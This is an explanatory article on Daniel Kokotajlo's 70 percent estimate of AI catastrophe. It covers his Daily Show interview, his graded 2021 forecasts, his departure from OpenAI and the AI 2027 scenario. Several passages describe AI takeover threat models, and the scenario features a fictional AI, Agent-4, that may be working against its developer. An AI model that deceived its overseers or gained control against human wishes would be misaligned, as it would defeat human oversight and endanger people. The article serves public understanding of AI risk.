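# Daniel Kokotajlo's Daily Show warning of a 70 percent chance of AI catastrophe

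## What Kokotajlo said on The Daily Show

Daniel Kokotajlo is an artificial intelligence (AI) forecaster and a former researcher at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. In March 2026 he told *The Daily Show*, an American satirical news program, that there was a 70 percent chance of "all humans dead or something similarly bad", and guessed a timeframe of about five years. His estimate rests on the claims that companies may soon build AI that outdoes people at every kind of thinking, and that nobody yet knows how to give such an AI the goals its makers want. People who work on AI disagree about both claims and the number.

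Kokotajlo worked at OpenAI from 2022 to 2024 and now leads the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that published the scenario *AI 2027*. On leaving OpenAI he refused to sign a promise not to criticize the company and so, as the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours recounted when it had him on its podcast, risked giving up millions of dollars. (In the end he kept the money.)

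### The broadcast

According to TheTVDB (2026), an online episode guide, the episode aired on Comedy Central on March 24, 2026. Josh Johnson hosted, and his studio guest was the actor Sterling K. Brown. Ronny Chieng, a comedian and regular on the show, interviewed Kokotajlo in a separate recorded segment, "Ronny Chieng's Eye on AI". According to the synopsis, Kokotajlo explains why he believes "current AI poses a real extinction threat". That wording is slightly off, because the danger he described comes from AI that nobody has built yet.

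Chieng is not a neutral interviewer on AI. Two months later, in a comic speech to graduating students at Harvard, he said their generation's mission was "to destroy AI" (The A.V. Club, *The Daily Show's Ronny Chieng finally finds AI commencement speech*). The show has also covered the topic in other interviews. Chieng spoke to the forecaster Peter Wildeford about AI risk in December 2025, and Jon Stewart spoke to Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at the AI company Anthropic, in October 2026 (Previty, 2026, *'This Is More Sobering Than I Imagined'*).

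Wildeford's experience gives some idea of how these segments are made. When MartinBerlin (2025) shared the December segment on an online forum, in *Peter Wildeford featured on the Daily Show about the risks from AI*, a reader asked how much of the conversation had been organic. Wildeford replied that Chieng "had a bit of a script but also improvised a lot". Wildeford had no script, did not know what was in Chieng's, and called himself "very blind to the whole thing", but they did many takes, so he could adapt his answers.

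There is no obvious reason to think Chieng had changed his method by March. If he hadn't, Kokotajlo was speaking off the cuff, so his phrasing around the 70 percent figure can't be read as closely as a written forecast. An editor also cut a longer session down to a few minutes, so two answers that appear together on screen, or in a newspaper's account of the segment, may have come from different questions.

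### The case he made

Several outlets covered the piece. The fullest account, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI Could Make Humans Obsolete, Pose Extinction Risk, Say Ex-OpenAI Researcher*, includes part of an argument for that estimate along with the sentence that made the headlines: "There's a 70% chance of all humans dead or something similarly bad."

Kokotajlo's argument starts from the claim that AI progress will be fast and is "going to accelerate dramatically". This might lead to what people in the field call artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence. AGI is AI that can do virtually all cognitive tasks as well as people can. Authors disagree about how capable an AI must be to count as AGI, so a forecast date means little without the definition behind it. Superintelligence is AI that is better than the best humans at every cognitive task, and also faster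 and cheaper. In a podcast interview in July 2026, Kokotajlo added robots to the definition of superintelligence, so that the AI could also do whatever people do in the physical world.

On *The Daily Show*, Kokotajlo said, "There will be millions of AIs that are superintelligent." A company that has trained one model can run as many copies of it as its hardware allows. In the July interview he compared these copies to an army, since they all come from one model and take orders from the company that owns it.

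The next question in Kokotajlo's argument is whether that army would follow its orders. He said one of the field's core problems is making AIs have the "goals, values, et cetera that you want them to have". This is usually called alignment. An AI is aligned if it has the goals and values its developers meant it to have, and misaligned if it has others. Alignment is difficult because developers don't write a modern AI's goals in code. They train the system on examples and feedback, then try to find out from its behavior what it has learned to pursue. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, Kokotajlo thinks researchers still have no plan for making highly advanced systems behave safely.

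According to the same article, Kokotajlo said that switching off a misbehaving AI is simple today but won't stay simple, because companies and governments are building AI into their infrastructure, including military networks. The CSR Journal's *Former OpenAI Researcher Warns AI Risks May Emerge Sooner Than Expected* reports that he also described a further step on the show, in which robots run factories without people. An AI that depends on humans to keep its power stations and chip plants running has a practical reason to keep humans around, whatever its goals are. That reason disappears once machines can do the work. In July he described the same sequence in more detail. People hand over the jobs, put AIs in the military and let them advise politicians, until the AIs have enough real-world power that they no longer need anyone's cooperation. After that, he said, people have to hope the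 AIs are virtuous.

If that hope fails, AI systems gain lasting control over the world against human wishes, which is called an AI takeover. By this definition, a takeover may or may not involve deaths.

According to Kokotajlo, competition keeps the companies from stopping to solve the alignment problem first. A company that slows down to build better safeguards loses ground to one that does not, so all of them have a reason to cut corners. The press accounts paraphrase this point, but it matches what he said at more length in July, when he emphasized fear more than money. He said the heads of the leading AI companies distrust one another and worry that whoever gets to superintelligence first could become a dictator.

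The case is compressed, as one would expect on a comedy program, and every step is open to challenge. Progress might slow, alignment might turn out easier than it looks, or governments might step in. The 70 percent is Kokotajlo's judgment after weighing these possibilities, not the result of a formula that others could rerun.

### "Or something similarly bad"

P(doom) is an informal name for a person's estimate of the probability that AI will lead to an existential catastrophe. The term is less exact than it sounds, because "doom" is "a catch-all for several paths to catastrophe", according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). A companion piece, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), sorts the paths into two groups. In the first, people use very powerful AI as a weapon, for instance to create a biological one, and in the second, they lose control of the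 AI itself. Kokotajlo's reported remarks on *The Daily Show* are nearly all about losing control, but someone else could give the same probability while worrying mainly about terrorists.

Kokotajlo's warning covers different outcomes as well as different paths. He does not seem to have explained on air what he would count as "something similarly bad" to "all humans dead." Writers on existential risk normally use "existential catastrophe" for both extinction and outcomes in which people survive but lose their future for good, such as a takeover that leaves humanity alive but permanently powerless. The term would not cover a terrible war followed by recovery.

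Pairing extinction with "something similarly bad" is close to a stock phrase among people who work on AI safety. *Anthropic Whistleblower Breaks Down the Path* (2026) reproduces a September 2026 post on X by Samuel Marks, who leads a research team at Anthropic. Marks wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause "human extinction, or similarly bad outcomes". He added that this could happen within a few years, but gave no probability. So it seems fair to take Kokotajlo's "or something similarly bad" as a deliberate part of his claim, something he would have said in any setting.

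Kokotajlo's reply to a request for clarification complicates this. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East gives the reply as "extinction", and Telecomlive's *AI could lead to human extinction in just 5 years* gives it as "Correct. Extinction." This seems to narrow his claim to a 70 percent chance that everybody dies. But "Correct" suggests that he was agreeing to a paraphrase by Chieng. If Chieng had restated the whole sentence as a 70 percent chance of extinction, Kokotajlo accepted the narrower claim. If Chieng had only repeated "all humans dead", Kokotajlo was confirming that he meant those words literally, and the rest of his sentence still applied.

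His July interview on Steven Bartlett's podcast *The Diary of a CEO*, where he had two hours instead of a few minutes, favors the wider claim. "Everyone could die, you know?" he said, and immediately called this the classic loss-of-control scenario "or one version of it". A little later he said that people might create what is effectively a new species that rules the world in their place, "and then maybe we go the way of other extinct species". In that account the AIs take over first, and extinction may or may not follow. He then added, "That's one possibility. There's many more."

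Some of the other dangers he listed do not involve disobedient AI. Even if companies kept perfect control of their systems, he said, a tiny group could become oligarchs or dictators, because they would own the best strategists and the strongest military force in the world. He also mentioned a third world war and the loss of nearly everyone's job. He surely does not mean mass unemployment by "similarly bad", though he might mean a dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow. He has been rather vague about where he would draw the line, and so about which futures the 70 percent covers.

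Whoever wrote the podcast episode's title and blurb was less careful than Kokotajlo. The full title of The Diary Of CEO's *OpenAI Whistleblower FINALLY Speaks* (2026) includes the phrase "70% chance of going horribly wrong", while the blurb says he believes in "a 70% chance AI leads to human extinction". Those two claims could be far apart. If, for illustration, half of the possible catastrophes left people alive, a 70 percent chance of catastrophe would mean a 35 percent chance of extinction. Kokotajlo offered no such split on either program.

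### Seventy percent, and five years

The claim also circulated with a five-year deadline, but none of the quotations in the press accounts has Kokotajlo saying that there is a 70 percent chance of catastrophe within five years. He did say, "I would guess something like five years." MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East prints this as a separate remark, three paragraphs after the 70 percent figure and without the question that prompted it.

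Some outlets linked the 70 percent figure to a five-year deadline, which Kokotajlo had not done himself. The CSR Journal wrote of a 70 percent possibility of "significant human loss", including extinction "within the next five years". One paragraph later, the same article describes five years as the time people might have left to address the problem, which is a different claim. gentic.news' *Ex-OpenAI Researcher Daniel Kokotajlo Puts 70% Probability on AI-Caused Human Extinction* (2026) goes furthest. It leaves out the phrase "something similarly bad", and its headline ends with "by 2029", which is two years too early because five years from March 2026 runs to March 2031. The page is labeled "AI-generated" and relies on a social media post about the interview.

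Telecomlive was more careful. It reported extinction within five years as a possibility and separately gave the 70 percent figure, which applied "if current trends continue unchecked". The article did not put that condition in quotation marks, so the reporter may have added it. The condition matters because a forecast that assumes nobody changes course will be gloomier than one that allows for people doing so, at least if changing course would help. Kokotajlo plainly thinks it would, since he said in July that people can do a lot to steer things in a better direction.

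The five years may have referred to when superintelligence would arrive, or to when the catastrophe would come, if it comes. The chance of disaster by 2031 is quite different under each reading.

Take the arrival of superintelligence first. The 70 percent would then most naturally be a conditional probability, the probability of one thing given that another happens: here, catastrophe given that somebody builds superintelligence. To get the chance of both, one multiplies:

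P(superintelligence and catastrophe) = P(superintelligence) × P(catastrophe given superintelligence)

If there is, for illustration, a 60 percent chance of superintelligence within five years, and a 70 percent chance that it leads to catastrophe, the chance of both is 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.42, or 42 percent. The chance of one within those five years is a little lower, because the catastrophe could come some years after superintelligence does.

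Suppose the 70 percent was his estimate of the chance of catastrophe at any date, and five years was his best guess at the timing. If he meant five years as a median, then a catastrophe, if it happens, is as likely to come after five years as before. The chance of catastrophe within five years would then be 0.70 × 0.50, or 35 percent.

The headline version, 70 percent within five years with no conditions, is a much stronger claim. If the catastrophe can only come from superintelligence, it cannot be more likely than superintelligence itself, so the claim requires at least a 70 percent chance that somebody builds superintelligence in that time. If that chance were exactly 70 percent, catastrophe would have to be certain once superintelligence arrived. The table shows both calculations for a range of illustrative starting points.

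| Chance of superintelligence within five years | Overall chance of catastrophe, if superintelligence carries a 70% risk | Risk that superintelligence must carry to make the overall chance 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 35% | impossible |
| 60% | 42% | impossible |
| 70% | 49% | 100% |
| 80% | 56% | 87.5% |
| 90% | 63% | about 78% |

People might also cause a catastrophe with weaker AI, for instance by making a biological weapon, but this possibility does little to support the headline version. Even if superintelligence were certain to cause catastrophe, the chance of it arriving within five years is put at 60 percent, so futures without it would need a 25 percent chance of catastrophe to bring the total to 70 percent (0.60 + 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.70). Kokotajlo said nothing on the show to suggest that he rates the danger from weaker systems anywhere near that high.

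His own dates support the same conclusion. In the July interview he gave 2029 as his median for superintelligence and said it might take about ten years. Someone with those views could put the chance of superintelligence before March 2031 at 70 percent or more. But to get a 70 percent chance of catastrophe by then, they would also have to think that superintelligence means near-certain disaster, and Kokotajlo talks about it as a danger that people can still reduce. Most likely, he gave separate answers to two questions on the broadcast, and his estimate of the chance of catastrophe by 2031 was well under 70 percent, though still very high compared with other risks people discuss on television.

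Over a longer period, the distinction between the overall chance of catastrophe and the chance if superintelligence arrives matters much less. Someone who thinks superintelligence is 95 percent likely to arrive eventually, and 70 percent likely to end in catastrophe if it does, has an overall figure of 66.5 percent, close enough to round to 70 in conversation. That may be why Kokotajlo did not say which of the two he meant. He had already been using the number for some time, and the press had reported it in 2024.

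## 2021 to 2024: early forecasts and the first published 70 percent

People listen to Kokotajlo partly because an earlier forecast of his turned out well. In August 2021, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, he published *What 2026 looks like*, a story about how AI might develop in each year up to 2026. He was then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research nonprofit. He wrote a history of 2022, assumed it had come true, wrote a history of 2023 on that basis, and continued in the same way for later years. He had to make a lot up, and warned that he expected the real world to diverge from it quickly.

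The essay's predictions diverged from events less than Kokotajlo expected. Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, went through the essay with him for the magazine *Asterisk* and called the predictions "frighteningly accurate". Scott Alexander, who worked with Kokotajlo on AI 2027, wrote "He got it all right" in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, then listed things Kokotajlo got wrong.

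### The predictions, year by year

The verdicts below draw on Collier's interview, in which Kokotajlo graded himself, and on *Evaluating what 2026 looks like so far* (2025), a LessWrong post in which a reader graded the first three years. LessWrong is a forum popular with people who worry about AI risk. "Unclear" means a prediction was half right or is still disputed.

| Year | Prediction | Verdict | What happened |
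|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Chatbots are fun to talk to but erratic | Right | OpenAI released ChatGPT that November |
| 2022 | New models make GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, obsolete | Unclear | Kokotajlo later said he had expected somewhat better public models by December 2022 |
| 2023 | Hype soars, and revenue can repay training costs within about a year | Right | By the end of the year OpenAI's revenue was running at more than $2 billion a year |
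| 2023 | Self-driving cars don't seem to be coming soon | Unclear | Driverless taxis ran in Phoenix and San Francisco, but in few other places |
| 2024 | Companies refine their models instead of training much bigger ones | Unclear | The LessWrong grader counted this as a hit, but Collier pointed out that companies did train some bigger models |
| 2024 | The US and China fight over chips, with export controls | Right, but late | The US restricted exports in 2022 |
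| 2024 | New factories ease the chip shortage | Wrong | Few new factories could make AI chips, and the shortage got worse |
| 2024 | The hype fades because chatbots gain few new users | Wrong | Use kept growing |
| 2024 | Governments and campaigns flood the internet with AI propaganda | Probably wrong | Some did, but much less than Kokotajlo had feared |
| 2025 | AI plays Diplomacy, a board game about negotiation, as well as human experts | Right, but late | An AI called Cicero did so in 2022, though only against people who didn't know what it was |
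| 2025 | Models improve by running for longer, in "bureaucracies" | Right | Companies released reasoning models and AI agents |
| 2025 | Developers train agents largely on games | Wrong | They used math, coding and web research problems |
| 2025 | Researchers tempt AIs into treachery, with confusing results | Right | According to Collier, this "happened a lot" |
| 2026 | AI assistants become useful for serious work | Right | Kokotajlo and Collier agree on this one |
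| 2026 | Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots regularly | Right, but low | Kokotajlo now puts the number in the billions |
| 2026 | The internet splits into political territories, each with its own AI | Wrong | Left and right still share most platforms and models |
| 2026 | Chatbots talk at length about their own feelings and desires | Unclear | Companies have taken different approaches |

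The best of these forecasts is probably the one about bureaucracies, Kokotajlo's term for arrangements in which a model writes notes to itself, calls on other models and has them check its work. That is a fair description of what companies were selling four years later. In 2021, AI companies were mostly trying to make their models bigger. Kokotajlo wrote that by 2025 this would no longer be "what's cool", and that developers would get more out of a model by letting it work longer before it answered. He told Collier that he had kept asking what the obvious next step was, given the technology that already existed, and that he "kind of got lucky" with the exact years.

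The LessWrong grader split the chapters for 2022 to 2024 into 35 predictions and, going by the yearly figures, judged 19 completely right, 9 partly right or ambiguous, and 7 wrong. The post's totals don't quite add up, but more than half are right on any count. Accuracy fell for later years, from 7 of 9 completely right for 2022 to 7 of 16 for 2024. The grader spent about an hour on this rough assessment, relied mostly on intuition, and changed parts of it after showing it to Eli Lifland, a colleague of Kokotajlo's.

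These results are hard to judge without a comparison. The grader compared Kokotajlo's average score of 1.43, on a scale from 0 to 2, with the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's average of 0.82, but called the comparison somewhat unfair because Asimov was looking 36 years ahead on average. Other year-by-year stories from 2021 would make a fairer comparison, but almost nobody wrote any. Kokotajlo anticipated this in the essay, where he challenged future critics to produce a forecast of their own from the same year that was just as detailed and more accurate.

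The grader also noticed that the technical predictions did better than the ones about society, and the table shows much the same thing. Kokotajlo was good at predicting what engineers would build next, but worse at predicting how fast factories would go up or how political campaigns would use the technology. Collier suggested that people who expect fast AI progress tend to underestimate how long things take in the physical world. Kokotajlo disagreed, though he accepted the point about chip factories. He said he hadn't predicted robots everywhere and had, if anything, underestimated how quickly AI would spread through society.

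### From products to catastrophe

*What 2026 looks like* stops at 2026 because Kokotajlo never finished the 2027 chapter. In a later comment on the essay, he explained that AI takes over in his draft of that chapter, and that he found the takeover difficult to write, so he put the rest online first. His median date for advanced AI was about 2029 at the time. He wanted all this on the record because he suspected that many readers who thought such AI was decades away had agreed with the story without noticing where it was going.

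The chapters that people have graded end just before the part relevant to the 70 percent estimate. Nobody can grade the 2027 chapter yet, although Kokotajlo has changed his own dates since he drafted it.

Collier asked him how much his record should count in favor of his later forecasts. "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either," he said. The 2021 essay covered a few technological steps, from models that predict text to models that write it, reason in it and act as agents. *AI 2027* covers fewer years but more steps, including AI that speeds up AI research. He agreed that each added layer of speculation makes a story less likely to come true.

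Collier and Kokotajlo disagreed about how skeptical to be at the outset. Collier said she is more skeptical of a forecast the more it departs from anything in human history, and that at almost any moment in the past, people would have been right to bet against living through an industrial revolution. Kokotajlo replied that people are bad at judging which claims are extraordinary. He suggested comparing how far-fetched the 2021 essay would have seemed in 2021 with how far-fetched *AI 2027* seems now. That comparison is useful, but it only shows that a story that sounds like science fiction can come true, and plenty of such stories didn't.

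Kokotajlo's record is mainly evidence about how fast AI will advance. Suppose a reader sees a 30 percent chance that superintelligence arrives by some date, and a 10 percent risk of catastrophe if it does. His record might lead the reader to double the first number, which would raise the overall risk by that date from 3 percent to 6 percent, still far below 70 percent. To get much closer to 70, the reader would have to raise the second number, which depends on what goals the AI ends up with and how governments and companies respond. The essay made few predictions about either.

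The essay did include one forecast of a serious harm, the flood of propaganda, and Kokotajlo was too pessimistic about it. He told Collier that he usually explains this by saying that governments, companies and campaigns were slower to misuse the technology than he had feared, but that he was no longer sure this was right, since a well-run influence campaign would be hard to see from outside. One miss is limited evidence, but this forecast is the closest thing in the essay to a forecast of disaster.

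The essay also contained almost no probabilities, so it can't show whether Kokotajlo's 70 percent estimates are reliable, however many of its details turned out right. Testing that would require many predictions to which he gave a 70 percent chance, and about seven in ten should come true.

### The estimate in 2023

Kokotajlo was a researcher in OpenAI's governance division. He wrote internal scenarios about the future of AI, worked on tests for dangerous capabilities in models, and spent some time on a team that did reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results.

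Kokotajlo was already giving the 70 percent figure while he worked at OpenAI. "I think AI doom is 70% likely," he wrote in a forum discussion in 2023, adding that anyone who put it below about 20 percent was being "very unreasonable". He argued that a superintelligent AI could gain power by persuasion, hacking, engineering and warfare, perhaps over several years, so his case did not depend on exotic technology. He also argued that because developers want AIs that can carry out ambitious tasks in the real world, they will probably end up with AIs that have ambitious goals, which could easily differ from the intended ones. He agreed that an AI might leave people alive after taking over, but thought the takeover would be very bad anyway, which suggests that his figure covered more than extinction from early on.

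Another participant remembered him saying 85 percent not long before. Kokotajlo didn't dispute this, and explained why he had lowered his estimate. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most respected scientists in the field, had said publicly that they were worried. The public and people in power had responded to warnings about AI better than he expected, the big companies were admitting that superintelligence might kill everyone, and there had been some "cool progress" on alignment. He now thought it less likely that the companies would deny the danger and that governments would believe them. He thought the most likely bad future was one where governments passed rules too weak to help.

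He also gave a rough account of the other 30 percent. About a third of that came from the possibility of a technical breakthrough, most likely a way to make AIs honest. The other two thirds came from the possibility that people would agree not to build the dangerous kinds of AI for several years, long enough to find a lasting solution. He put the chance of that agreement at about 20 percent, which is consistent with the split, but the figures were plainly guesses made in conversation.

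Someone else in the discussion thought 20 to 30 percent was more reasonable, because people would put substantial effort into preventing a catastrophe and AI itself could help. The word "unreasonable" also drew an objection. A 70 percent chance means odds of 7 to 3, and a 20 percent chance means odds of 1 to 4. Moving from the lower estimate to the higher one takes evidence that is about nine times as likely to appear if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Moving from 90 to 99 percent takes a larger factor, 11. Two sensible people could therefore end up at 20 and 70 percent without either having made a bad mistake. Kokotajlo accepted the arithmetic but not the conclusion. It seemed to him that things would go badly by default, with a few unlikely ways for them to go well, and he couldn't see how an informed person could believe the reverse.

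Kokotajlo wrote that he would be "much more optimistic" if he thought there was more time. When another commenter argued that humanity might get through with fairly basic safety measures, he gave that about a 10 percent chance of working, mainly because he thought AI would arrive before companies put even basic measures in place. So his record on the pace of AI also has some bearing on the second half of his case, at least for readers who agree that haste is a large part of the danger.

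Kokotajlo said he had thought through his views on timing extremely well, at least compared with most people, but felt "much more uncertain and unstable about p(doom)". The 70 percent figure therefore doesn't have the same standing as his forecasts about chatbots.

### Resignation and the equity dispute

Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in April 2024. On his LessWrong profile, quoted in Gizmodo's *Daniel Kokotajlo*, he gave the reason as "losing confidence that it would behave responsibly around the time of AGI". He told Vox that he had joined with "substantial hope" that OpenAI would become more responsible as it approached AGI, but had "gradually lost trust" in its leaders (*Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI [updated]* reproduces the statement). He told *The New York Times* that he had urged Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to "pivot to safety", and that Altman had seemed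 to agree but little had changed.

Others who resigned that year included Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who together led the team responsible for controlling future superintelligent systems, according to Fortune (2024). Leike complained publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Not everyone who left gave a reason, so they may not all have shared Kokotajlo's view of the company, let alone his estimate.

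OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement that, according to a Vox report quoted by Willison (2024), forbade them from criticizing the company for the rest of their lives. Even admitting that the agreement existed would break it. Anyone who refused to sign could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned as part of their pay.

Kokotajlo refused, and expected to lose about $2 million. On LessWrong, *simeon_c's Shortform* suggested that donors make up some of the loss. Kokotajlo replied that the equity was probably at least 85 percent of his family's net worth, but that they were doing fine. He said he had wanted to remain free to criticize OpenAI, though he didn't yet know what he would say and was "a bit scared of media attention". He was still under the confidentiality obligations he had accepted when he joined, so he could give his opinion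 of the company but not reveal its secrets.

Vox published its report on May 17, 2024. The next day Altman apologized, saying OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he hadn't known about the threat in the exit papers. Within days Vox had obtained company documents that cast doubt on his account. Gizmodo reported that Altman and other senior executives had signed papers that put former employees' equity at risk. OpenAI then said it would not cancel vested equity even if people had refused to sign. It dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released most former employees who had already agreed to it.

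Kokotajlo confirmed that same month that he still had his equity, so later accounts that he "lost" the money or "walked away from" it are wrong. He made the decision believing it would cost him most of what his family owned, and for a few weeks he had good reason to think it had. simeon_c later wrote that press coverage had pushed OpenAI to give the equity back, while Altman maintained that the company had never taken it.

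Few people would risk that much money for a view they didn't hold, so the episode is decent evidence that he believes what he says about AI risk, but it doesn't show whether he is right.

### "Right to Warn" and the figure in print

On June 4, 2024, Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Six of them signed anonymously. They argued that AI companies have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight and don't have to share what they know about the risks with governments or the public. Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report crimes, and much of what worried the signatories was legal.

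They asked companies for four commitments:

- to stop using agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and stop threatening people's equity for it
- to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organization
- to let employees discuss risks in public, as long as they protect trade secrets
- not to punish people who release confidential information about risks after other channels have failed

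The first request describes almost exactly what had happened to Kokotajlo.

Kevin Roose, a technology columnist, reported on the group in *The New York Times* the same day. He wrote that Kokotajlo saw a 70 percent chance that advanced AI would "destroy or catastrophically harm" humanity and a 50 percent chance of AGI by 2027. The article did not give a date for the catastrophe.

Roose was paraphrasing, and his phrase "catastrophically harm" is looser than what Kokotajlo said on television two years later, since it could include a disaster that humanity eventually recovers from. Nothing suggests that Kokotajlo meant a milder outcome in 2024, since he had used the same number in 2023 for an AI takeover and its consequences. He used it again in March 2026. Kokotajlo has kept the figure for years while calling it unstable, so it is probably best read as a round number for "more likely than not,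 but far from certain".

An OpenAI spokeswoman told the paper that the company was proud of its safety record, believed in its scientific approach to risk and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. Her statement did not address Kokotajlo's 70 percent estimate.

When OpenAI opposed SB 1047 that summer, a California bill to regulate the risks of advanced AI, Kokotajlo said he was disappointed but not surprised. The Decoder reported that he also co-signed a letter to the state's governor, in which he repeated that he had resigned because he no longer trusted OpenAI to develop its systems "safely, honestly, and responsibly". Meanwhile, he had gone back to writing scenarios, and this time he meant to continue past 2026.

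## April 2025: the AI 2027 scenario

The new scenario, *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, came out on April 3, 2025. It follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain from mid-2025 to October 2027, when a committee has to decide whether the company should keep using an AI that may be working against it. It then describes two possible outcomes, and in one of them AI kills everyone in 2030. The 2021 essay had stopped just before this part of the story.

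### How the team wrote it

In *50*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, Eli Lifland said he wrote most of the first draft in early 2024 with some help from Kokotajlo (Filan, 2026). Lifland ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of a forecasting program at the research institute RAND. Thomas Larsen, who had founded an AI safety advocacy group, joined about six months later. Romeo Dean, a Harvard student, forecast how much computing power each side would have and how well it could protect its secrets. Scott Alexander, the blogger who admired Kokotajlo's 2021 essay, volunteered to rewrite the drafts to make them more fun to read.

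They wrote the scenario one period at a time, as Kokotajlo had in 2021, until they reached an ending. Then they threw it out and started again, many times. More than 100 people commented on drafts.

The team also drew on about 25 war games. According to AI Futures Project's *About Us*, a game lasts four hours and has 8 to 14 players, who have included AI company researchers, congressional staffers and journalists. Play starts in April 2027, when an American company has just built an AI that outperforms its best programmers and China has stolen a copy. Most games end in superintelligence, though the AI doesn't always do what people intended, and a few have ended in a third world war. The games can't show whether such an AI will exist in 2027, because the rules assume it. They are better evidence of how governments and companies might behave under such pressure, although players with nothing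 at stake may be more reckless than real officials.

Five research supplements accompany the story, on computing power, timelines, takeoff, AI goals and security. Lifland told Filan that the story was only partly based on models built beforehand. Its computing figures came straight from the forecast, but the work on timelines and takeoff came later, when moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have meant a lot of rewriting. Those two supplements therefore mainly explain the team's reasoning, and their agreement with the story about 2027 isn't independent evidence for that date.

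Lifland also said that in choosing what to include, they tried to get the big points right and accepted that most of the details would be wrong. He recalled giving the goals that the AIs have in the story a probability of perhaps 10 or 20 percent. They also couldn't just pick the most likely event each month, because the story would then leave out every surprise. Something with a 3 percent chance of happening in any given month probably won't happen next month, but it has about a 52 percent chance of happening within two years. Lifland thought their story probably still had too few surprises.

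### Why 2027

"AI 2027" presents its scenario as a forecast and "emphatically" not as a recommendation. The forecast starts from a trend in the time horizons of AI models, as measured by METR, an organization that tests them. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that it can complete at a given success rate. On coding tasks the time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2024, and about every four months after that. If the doubling kept getting faster, by March 2027 AIs would succeed 80 percent of the time at software tasks that take a skilled person years. In the scenario this is enough to automate coding at an AI company, though "AI 2027" treats the time horizon required as very uncertain.

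The 2027 in the title is the year Kokotajlo and his colleagues thought AGI was most likely to arrive. Their median dates, by which they gave AGI a 50 percent chance, were later, ranging from 2028 to 2035 according to AI Futures Project's *Footnotes*. Kokotajlo's own median was 2027 when the team started writing, but it had moved somewhat later by the time they published.

The mode and the median differ because AGI can't arrive much sooner than expected but could arrive much later. Suppose a forecaster gives it a 10 percent chance of arriving in 2026, 20 percent in 2027, 15 percent in 2028 and 10 percent in 2029, and spreads the other 45 percent over later years. The mode is 2027, the most likely single year, but the median is 2029, when the cumulative chance first passes 50 percent. This forecaster thinks there is only a 30 percent chance of AGI by the end of 2027.

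The authors explained this in the scenario's first footnote, where many readers evidently missed it, and in November 2025 they added a note to the main page. They also warned that everything after 2026 was much less certain than what came before, and that AI might go from doing most of an engineer's job to outdoing people at everything up to five times faster or slower than in the story. (A month after that note, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old model had.)

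### How AI research speeds itself up

OpenBrain concentrates on AI that can do AI research, because that will help it build the next AI sooner. In early 2026 its engineers use a model called Agent-1 as an assistant, and the company's algorithms improve 50 percent faster than they would without it. Agent-2 triples the pace in January 2027, and each researcher in effect manages a team of AIs. China steals a copy of Agent-2 in February.

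In March, thousands of copies of Agent-2 help OpenBrain build Agent-3, which codes better than any human. The company runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, equivalent to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed. People still help choose which experiments to run, because training an AI to judge research ideas is harder than training it to write code. By September, OpenBrain has Agent-4, which is also better than any human at judging research ideas, and the staff can barely follow what it is doing.

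One of the techniques in this loop already exists. Developers let a model spend far more computing power than usual on a problem, for instance by making many attempts and keeping the best one. They then train a new model to reach the same answers faster and with less computing power, and repeat the process with that model. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo became superhuman at the board game Go this way. Research ideas are much harder to judge than the result of a Go game, but the scenario assumes that by 2027 AIs can judge them well enough for the technique to work on research too.

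In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) measure the speedup with a progress multiplier. The multiplier is 5 if a company with AI makes as much progress in one week as it would in five weeks without AI. Progress here means better algorithms, which produce a more capable model from the same computing power. The table shows the values they chose and how long a year of ordinary progress would take at each one.

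| Milestone | What the AI can do | Progress multiplier | Time to make a year of ordinary progress | Date in the race ending | Time people would need, without AI, to reach the next milestone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The best human coder's job in AI research, but faster and cheaply enough to run many copies | 5 | About 10 weeks | March 2027 | 4 years |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The same, for all of AI research | 25 | About 2 weeks | August 2027 | 19 years |
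| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, vastly better than the best human | 250 | About a day and a half | November 2027 | 95 years |
| Superintelligence | Every cognitive task, much better than the best human | 2,000 | Just over 4 hours | December 2027 | |

In the first row, a year's worth of progress in algorithms alone takes 52 weeks ÷ 5 = 10.4 weeks. (The story uses a multiplier of 4 at this point, which gives 13 weeks.) AI 2027 estimates that about half of all AI progress comes from better algorithms and the other half from more computing power, which keeps growing at its usual rate. So when the multiplier reaches 10 in June 2027, AI as a whole advances only about five times as fast as normal.

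Progress at a high multiplier may also be short-lived. Suppose the cost of training a model as good as GPT-4 would normally halve every year. With a multiplier of 100, it would halve every 3.65 days. But if human researchers would have run out of improvements after five to ten years, the AIs would run out after 18 to 37 days.

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how long people without AI would need to get from each milestone to the next using the same computers, then divided that time by a multiplier that rises along the way. They gave a 15 percent chance that a superhuman coder would already be a superhuman AI researcher. Otherwise, they thought people would need about four years to turn one into the other. Four years of work takes almost ten months at a multiplier of 5 and about two months at a multiplier of 25. Because the multiplier climbs from 5 to 25 during this period, the estimate falls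 in between, at about four months in their simulation.

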